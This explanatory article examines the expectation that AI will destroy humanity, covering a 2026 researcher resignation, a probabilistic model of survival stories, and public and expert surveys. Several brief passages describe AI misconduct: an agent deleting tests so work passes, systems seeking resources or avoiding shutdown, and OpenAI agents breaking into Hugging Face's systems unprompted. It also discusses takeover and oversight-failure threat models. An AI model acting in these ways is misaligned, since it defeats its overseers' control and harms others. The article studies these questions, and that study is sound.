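# The expectation that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity: where it comes from and whether it is justified

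## What is expected, and what would make the expectation reasonable

The people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to destroy humanity include members of the public, philosophers, and some of the engineers and executives who build the most advanced systems. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), who does not share the expectation, traces it in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* to the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1983 that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Vinge later took up I. J. Good's 1965 argument that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people need to make, because it could design its successors.

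An AI system is software that does things people need thought to do, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or proving a theorem. The leading systems grew out of large language models, the best known of which are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Engineers train such a model on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks, rather than writing the rules by which it answers, and nobody can fully understand what forms inside it. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps. A person gives it a task, and it plans, uses tools such as a web browser, checks the results and continues without asking permission each time. A superintelligence would be an AI system that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. The route to it that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve other AI systems, which then improve their successors,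 with less and less human work.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. If a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, that is misalignment on a small scale. It requires neither hatred nor consciousness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) starts from this point and argues that a system may act to gain resources or stay switched on, without wishing anyone harm, because both can help with almost any task. The paper adds that not every capable system need behave this way. Alignment is the research that tries to prevent misalignment. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster.

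### From one sentence in 2023 to September 2026

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence public statement that the world should treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, which Klainerman finds paradoxical given how hard they pursue the technology. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, which is probably one reason so many people could sign it.

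The subject reached a mass audience three years later. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of a model's training. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that those at Anthropic build it anyway because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces almost the whole thread. Coxon's claim was narrower than many summaries of it. Stanciuc's (2026) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, not fake. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according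 to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

Coxon was fairly junior, and his warning was not new. In July nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to regulate the technology and slow its pace. According to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Coxon's thread gained attention once a more senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, agreed with it. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Like Coxon, he described the risk from present models as low. The warnings also followed a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test in July, broke into the systems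 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the resignation post had more than 115 million views by the evening of 9 September. Politicians reacted within a day. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on a "catastrophic risk" and reports that Bernie Sanders, from the opposite end of politics, pointed to public support for a ban on superintelligence. By 12 September, three senators who had disagreed about AI were backing the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models. Klainerman responded to these events by predicting a moralising mass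 movement for a complete halt to AI research, and called it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

### Four outcomes that people run together

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in the same week that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The phrase in parentheses is vague, and people use "doom" to mean at least four different things.

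Extinction is the death of every human being, with no human descendants. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that it needs a separate argument, because a very great disaster does not necessarily reach everyone. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some may adapt. An argument that humanity will go extinct therefore has to show how the harm starts, how it spreads across the world, why nobody stops it, and why no group of survivors holds out or recovers, with separate evidence for each step.

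A catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity (a tenth, in one forecasting survey) but not everyone. Civilisation may or may not recover, and Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent collapse as an existential outcome even though people remain alive.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. This could happen without a prior disaster and while people remain prosperous. They might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until they have no realistic way of taking the decisions back.

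Succession is the replacement of humans by machine or hybrid beings that carry on some of what humans value. There is no agreement on whether humanity would have survived in this case. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) list an unusual form of survival in which people upload their minds and merge with their AI creations. They also cite Richard Posner's remark that we think of early hominids as having died out, not as having become us.

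A probability for one of these outcomes cannot stand in for a probability of another, and Hubinger's figure shows why. He gave more than 10%, for the killing of all humans, within a decade. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that a "moderate optimist" should put the chance of doom at 6.25%. Side by side in a headline, the two would look like neighbouring opinions. But Cappelen and colleagues count three things as doom: extinction, a drastic reduction of the population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that humans no longer control their own destiny. They also look ahead a few thousand years. In symbols, with E for extinction, N for near-extinction and A for loss of autonomy,

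P(E) ≤ P(E or N or A),

and a longer period can only raise either side. So on the philosophers' definition Hubinger's own figure would have to be above 10%, and perhaps far above it. The moderate optimist's 6.25%, meanwhile, is only a ceiling on that person's probability of extinction. The probability itself might be 5% or 0.1%, and for the next ten years it would be lower again.

### The argument in two premises

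Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening human survival. This may not require superintelligence. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they ran much of the economy and controlled weapons. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false and why. Cappelen and colleagues identify four ways a premise could fail, which they call survival stories.

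The science may be too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to destroy humanity. Perhaps intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing, or perhaps larger language models will never learn to plan. In reply, the authors point to AI's improvement so far and to the prospect of AI systems doing AI research. They add that some obstacles people cite, such as a shortage of human text to train on, matter more over the next few decades than over the next few thousand years.

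Humanity might ban the research, but governments disagree about the danger, everyone has something to gain from better systems, and whoever stops alone lets rivals get ahead. Accidents could change this, though small ones may not be persuasive, and ones large enough to persuade everybody are less likely to happen. Coxon hopes they will change it. He thinks the Hugging Face attack has made agreements between American companies more feasible, and that a temporary ban on improving the models may be necessary.

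Powerful AI systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy anyone, even if they were indifferent to humanity. The paper argues that competition for scarce resources could still give them a reason, as could human attempts to keep control. It also argues that if a system ignored people and went off to explore space, its makers would have a commercial motive and would build another that was more useful to them.

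Or humans might reliably detect dangerous systems and switch them off, but this oversight would have to keep working. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of at least one fatal failure in a thousand years would be about 63%.

Doom requires all four safeguards to fail. If t, b, a and o are the chances that the technical barrier, the ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed, then

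P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − b)(1 − a)(1 − o).

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
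| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

None of these inputs is a measurement, but the table shows how moderate disagreements multiply. The pessimist and the strong optimist differ ninefold about each safeguard and 6,561-fold about destruction. The authors conclude that a probability below 5% takes more confidence than the evidence supports. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the first two safeguards will work must give the other two, between them, more than a 75% chance to get below 5%.

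Someone can fear destruction without expecting it, that is, without thinking it more likely than not. By the same formula, a person who gives the four safeguards equal odds would expect destruction only if they put each one below about 16%. Of the imaginary people, only the pessimist expects it. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is alarming, but it is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive.

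A weakness of the method is that it counts humanity as destroyed if all four stories fail, which deliberately puts the burden of proof on the optimist. A reader who thinks that scattered survivors might hold out against hostile machines will want to add a fifth safeguard, which at even odds would halve every figure in the last column. The paper allows for such additions but expresses doubt that they would vindicate the strong optimist. The figures also depend heavily on the long horizon. A technical barrier that lasts thirty years would make Coxon wrong about this decade, even though it would not protect humanity over three thousand years.

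### Where the main positions stand

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps that fit the two premises fairly well. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without gaining radically new powers, so they in effect deny the first premise. Klainerman also denies it, at least for the foreseeable future, because he sees no sign that present systems can invent new conceptual frameworks or keep improving themselves without people. Adherents of the dominance doctrine accept the first premise but reject the second, because they think that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it, and through it everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept both premises. As the paper describes them, they expect extinction or permanent disempowerment, so its classification combines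 two of the four outcomes. People who would welcome machine successors accept much of the story but object to the word "destroy".

Other critics object to the attention the subject gets. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that focusing on distant extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does now. They could be right about priorities even if both premises were true.

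Much of the disagreement is hard to see because speakers leave out premises. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down prominent speakers' statements about AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, and found at least one unspoken premise behind 76% of the conclusions. Within a given topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of types of premise, which is some evidence against the idea that one side argues from feeling alone.

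### Three questions to keep apart

The belief that AI will end humanity raises three questions: what causes people to hold it, whether those causes discredit it, and whether the arguments for it succeed. People discussing the subject constantly switch between these questions, often within a sentence.

Some people suspect that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products look powerful. Coxon tried to answer this suspicion about motives by telling Mills that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested and had nothing more to gain from its valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, his earlier employer. If he is sincere, there is one less reason to discount his testimony, but his sincerity is not evidence of whether oversight of a superintelligence would work.

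Suppose the suspicion were correct and the fear inside the companies were mostly salesmanship. Philosophers would call this kind of objection a debunking argument, which claims that a belief is unjustified because what caused it is unconnected to whether it is true. To succeed, the argument has to show that people would have come to believe the same thing whether or not it was true. Even then, it would undermine only the believers' justification for their confidence. It would not change whether the two premises are true, and somebody who first met the idea in a film may since have found a good argument for it.

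## What the public says when asked

Between 27% and 73% of Americans share some version of the expectation that AI will destroy humanity, depending on how pollsters word the question. The polling company YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 adults in April of that year and has repeated the question several times since. Four other polls worded it differently. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports one that YouGov conducted for Yahoo, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents one by the American magazine The Argument. The other two appeared in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes one that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports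 the other.

| Poll | Date | People asked (US) | What they agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concerned about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% (19% very, 27% somewhat) |
| Yahoo/YouGov, via Android Central | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, via Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
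| Politico, via The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% (38% very, 35% somewhat) |

### Concern, risk and likelihood

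Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A person can be very concerned about a house fire and still think it unlikely, and someone who thinks extinction has a 2% chance of happening could truthfully tell a pollster they are very concerned.

Quinnipiac's question also contains the weakest claim in the table, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" humanity's survival, and the largest share of respondents agreed with it. They could agree without thinking that AI will end humanity. The 73% does not prove that opinion jumped in September 2026, because WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that three years earlier, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race.

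Respondents to the Politico poll chose from a single scale, so its results show how much the share who see a risk depends on the threshold. Of all adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% chose an answer above "moderate", and 17% said "almost certain". According to the Russian news site 72news.ru, 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. "Moderate" does not correspond to a specific probability, so one respondent might consider Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" moderate and another might consider it significant.

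"Likely" should be the strictest of these words, yet questions using it produced both 27% and 53%. Part of the gap may come from the option "somewhat likely", which people seem to choose for things they find only possible. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of these respondents, 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62% said the same of an act of God. At least 32% must therefore have said both (70 + 62 − 100), although humanity can end only once. Most of them probably meant that either could well happen.

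In that poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% called it likely. The gap nearly disappears when both questions offer a "somewhat" option, which suggests that the answer options matter at least as much as whether the question asks about concern or likelihood. The Argument's figure may also be lower because it sampled registered voters, or because of the questions that came before. Asking random halves of one sample the Yahoo and The Argument versions would show whether the wording explains the difference.

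Naming a cause can raise concern. Before YouGov mentioned any particular threat, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. When it then asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone concerned about a specific cause ending the human race is also concerned about the human race ending, so the general figure should be at least as high as any of the specific ones. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more probable than the broader event that contains it. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change, and just ahead of an act of God.

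### Changes since 2023

YouGov has repeated its original question several times, and the figure fell before rising again. It went from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, in a poll of 1,989 adults, and to 36% by the end of 2024, in a poll of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs reports. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, when it asked 1,112 people. The ten-point fall is well outside the margin of error of three or four points that YouGov gives for its smaller polls. It happened while AI models were improving quickly, so the public cannot simply have been reacting to what the models could do.

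Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found much the same pattern with a milder question about whether people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats, fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and hardly changed among moderates in both parties. The national figure was 52% in both years, so the total alone does not show these changes.

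The change probably happened because many people take their view of AI partly from politicians they trust, and President Trump has dismissed the warnings. Better models or new accidents are a less likely cause, because they should have changed opinion in both parties. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, had guessed that AI risk would eventually become a liberal issue. Part of the shift may also have little to do with extinction, since people who have come to dislike AI in general will probably answer every question about it more pessimistically. Pew found that the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely moved.

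Democrats and Republicans differ less on whether AI could destroy humanity than on AI risk in general. In a late September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of each group chose "almost certain". Most of the difference came from the next answer down, "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

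It is harder to say how Coxon's resignation and the arguments that followed affected public opinion, because the September polls did not repeat an earlier question about extinction. Quinnipiac did repeat a different question, and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March.

### Six countries, and a mix-up

Public First also put Politico's questions to people in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany, for a total of 12,407 adults including the Americans. More than half of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and nearly two-thirds did in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and France. These figures come from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

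Digi24 reports that, on a separate question about a pause, the share who think AI is already good enough and want to pause its development to reduce the risks ran from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. The Express Tribune puts American support for a pause at 48%. 72news.ru presents the answers to this question as the share who see "such risks", giving 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. Its American figure is about 15 points lower than the share of Americans who see at least a moderate risk.

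If 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of destruction and 48% want a pause, at least 15% see the risk but do not support a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work, or fear that another country would get ahead. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% would accept falling behind for the sake of safety, while almost half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if that meant taking risks.

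People in all six countries tended to think that AI workers who warn of extinction are sincere. In the United States, about half thought the industry's leaders were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. All six countries are wealthy Western democracies, so the poll cannot show how common the expectation is in China, India or Africa.

### Do people mean it?

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly 25% called extinction likely without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. Most people who treat AI as a leading political issue therefore seem to do so for some other reason.

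Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. YouGov's (2026) figures fit this. Of the 1,099 people it asked in the spring, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own life a lot. Given a list of feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared". Jain also thinks opinion could change fast once the danger becomes real. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. The Argument finished its interviews before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the 6% may already be out of date.

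A low ranking does not prove that people are insincere. They could name only two issues, and some might think that extinction is likely but distant, or that voting could not prevent it.

The Yahoo poll casts more doubt on what people mean. It offered five statements about the future of AI, and between 53% and 64% of respondents called each of them somewhat or very likely. One was that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (61%), and another was that it will become so intellectually advanced that humans cannot control it (63%). At least 24% must have called both likely, and it is hard to see how both could be true. At least 14% must have combined "never surpass" with "destroy humanity". These two can be reconciled, since someone could use an AI system as a weapon even if it were no cleverer than people. But when majorities agree with statements that seem to conflict,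 some people are probably agreeing with whatever they read, and this would also inflate the 53% who called the destruction of humanity likely.

Another commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion went further and argued that people who know nothing about a subject give answers that don't reflect real belief and are very easily swayed. YouGov's two polls of April 2023 are a fair test of whether such answers are easily swayed. In the first poll, people answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause before the one about extinction, and one of those earlier questions mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that this had primed respondents. For the second poll, YouGov moved or dropped the earlier questions, listed AI among eight other threats and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The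 result was again 46%. Answers invented on the spot should have changed more.

Inexperience with AI does not adequately explain the concern either. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy organisation, called the results of the Politico poll a classic technology panic among people who have heard frightening stories and have not yet felt the benefits. If so, people who use AI should worry less about extinction, but in the April 2023 poll 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. Age probably accounts for some of this difference, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with only 30% of those aged 65 or over. Still, MarketingProfs reports a similar pattern for late 2024, when concern reached 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI.

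People who express this concern often have in mind humans using AI to do harm, rather than a machine with its own aims. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. So the 73% who are concerned about human survival cannot all be thinking chiefly of misalignment. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) did find that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would do "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Both findings are about harm, which is far short of killing everyone.

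More people worry about ordinary harms than about extinction. When YouGov asked 2,177 people about technology in general in February and March 2026, without naming AI, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy. Public support for restraint extends well beyond the people who expect extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% want AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said this. Politicians who cite such majorities as proof that the public expects to die are reading too much into them.

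### An evening at Harvard

Unlike the polls above, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) asked people for a probability, though its group was much smaller and less typical. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard, arguing that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

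People filled in the same anonymous survey on their phones before and after. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the paper calculates averages from the midpoints. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys with responses that could be matched.

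The mean before the talk was 50.5%, far above what surveys of AI researchers have found. This is little evidence of what the public thinks, because the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they were estimating the chance of either extinction or disempowerment, assuming nobody intervenes. Some may also have picked the middle range, which the survey described as "roughly a coin flip", because they had no idea. On average they reported only moderate confidence in their answers. The group was also unusual in that 93% agreed before the talk with the one-sentence statement of 2023 on extinction risk, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

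Afterwards the mean was 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer at all. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down, and how much they had known before made a large difference:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
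| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result in the expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is at most a hint. The rise among newcomers is better supported but has several possible explanations. They may have heard good arguments for the first time. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The paper acknowledges that anonymity reduces this pressure but does not remove it. No comparison group heard a talk by a sceptic, and Soares was studying the effect of his own speech. Confidence rose along with the estimates, most of all among the newcomers, who had spent about an hour on the subject.

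Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well and people who hardly knew them had given similar estimates, so the audience's 50% figure apparently did not come from long study of the case for doom.

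## What specialists and forecasters estimate

AI researchers give much lower figures than the Harvard audience did. In the latest large survey, about half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. The survey is part of a series that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, began in 2016.

### Researchers who publish on AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round. The 2,778 participants, 15% of those contacted, had published in six leading AI journals and conferences the year before. They were asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts wrote three versions of the question and randomly gave each researcher one.

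| What might cause the outcome (autumn 2023) | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median estimate for losing control of AI was twice as high as the one for AI advances ending humanity in any way. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine, much as naming nuclear weapons raised concern about extinction in YouGov's poll. Limiting the question to 100 years made little difference, which suggests that people who see a risk mostly expect it within a century.

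Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. They imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. This is surprising because respondents had to assume that such machines will exist, which should have raised the figure. Having to assign probabilities to good outcomes too may have made them more careful. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

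AI Impacts collected answers for its next round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of the recipients responded. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the general version of the question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

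The doubling of the median in a little over a year overstates the change in opinion. People like round numbers, so a median tends to stay at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, between 41% and 51% had answered 10% or more, depending on the version. The mean on the general version rose by only two points.

The answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the incidents of summer 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds people to survey. A newer poll by the news site Cybernews does little to fill these gaps. It surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle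 l'humanité ?*. That is not obviously higher than in 2024, but the sample is too small to detect a modest change, and asking about a "catastrophe" is a different question.

### How a few people raise the average

The researchers' 1,321 answers in 2023 had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, so someone can make researchers sound alarmed or calm by choosing which figure to quote.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 90%. The median is the point with half the answers on either side, here 5%. The mean is

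(0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 15 + 30 + 90) / 10 = 16.3%.

More than half of that total comes from one person. If she had said 20% instead of 90%, the mean would be 9.3% and the median would still be 5%.

Sceptics have no such influence. If the researcher who answered 1% said one in a million instead, which is ten thousand times lower, the mean would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. So the mean mostly reflects how many people are very worried, and how worried they are. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but it would be the same even if the most worried tenth of the profession were certain of doom. Someone deciding on precautions would want to know if they were.

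### Why a catastrophe is not an extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

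| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The smallest event that counts would kill about 830 million of the world's 8.3 billion people and leave almost 7.5 billion alive. AI killing everyone within five years would also count, so an expert's probability of sudden extinction can be no higher than their answer.

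The question also leaves out disempowerment. Someone who is sure that AI systems will take over but leave everyone alive should answer 0% here and close to 100% in the AI Impacts survey. Both surveys have a median of 10%, but for different events, so neither figure is a check on the other.

Nor is 10% the panel's overall estimate, since it applies only if progress is rapid. A person who accepted the median figures, gave rapid progress a 30% chance and treated everything else as slow would arrive at

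0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so widespread that a catastrophe not involving it is hard to imagine, while others thought that other causes would remain serious on their own. They also disagreed about whether smaller accidents would frighten governments into acting before anything could kill hundreds of millions of people.

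The panel's members of the public were less pessimistic than its experts about a much smaller disaster, an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. They gave it a 35% chance, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. This is hard to reconcile with polls in which 27% to 53% of Americans call the end of humanity through AI likely. The polls set no date, and the samples differ, but people also seem to answer more cautiously when they have to give a number.

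### Who gets asked

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity's survival. Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

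People rarely devote their careers to preventing something they consider very unlikely. Those who study the arguments for AI risk and find them weak tend to move on to other work, so surveys of people who study AI risk miss them. The remaining people may still be right. Volcanologists may also worry more than most people about volcanoes, and that is no reason to ignore them. But volcanologists can point to past eruptions, whereas the summit's attendees had mainly arguments, and the survey cannot show how many competent people found those arguments unconvincing.

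Even this group did not put the chance of extinction at 25%. One attendee thought extinction was less than 10% likely but saw a significant chance that humanity would be permanently disempowered. Another would not have counted a future in which humans deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many human values.

A team at University College London got a result that appears to be the opposite. In the summer of 2024 it asked more than 4,200 AI researchers from more than 90 countries what one thing most worried them about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, explains that the question was open-ended and that people, not software, ultimately sorted the answers into categories. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, while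 9% saw more risks than benefits.

The headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) misdescribes this finding, because each researcher could name only one worry. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, most of the American voters who consider extinction likely do not rank AI among their top political issues. The AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 show how the two results fit together. Portfolio reports that 83% of them thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The 3% figure does show that extinction is not the first thing most AI researchers think of when somebody mentions the dangers of their work, which a survey cannot measure if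 it brings up extinction itself.

Critics have complained that the respondents to AI Impacts' surveys are a skewed group. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in 2023 and that another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it. If many sceptics stayed away, the published risk estimates are too high.

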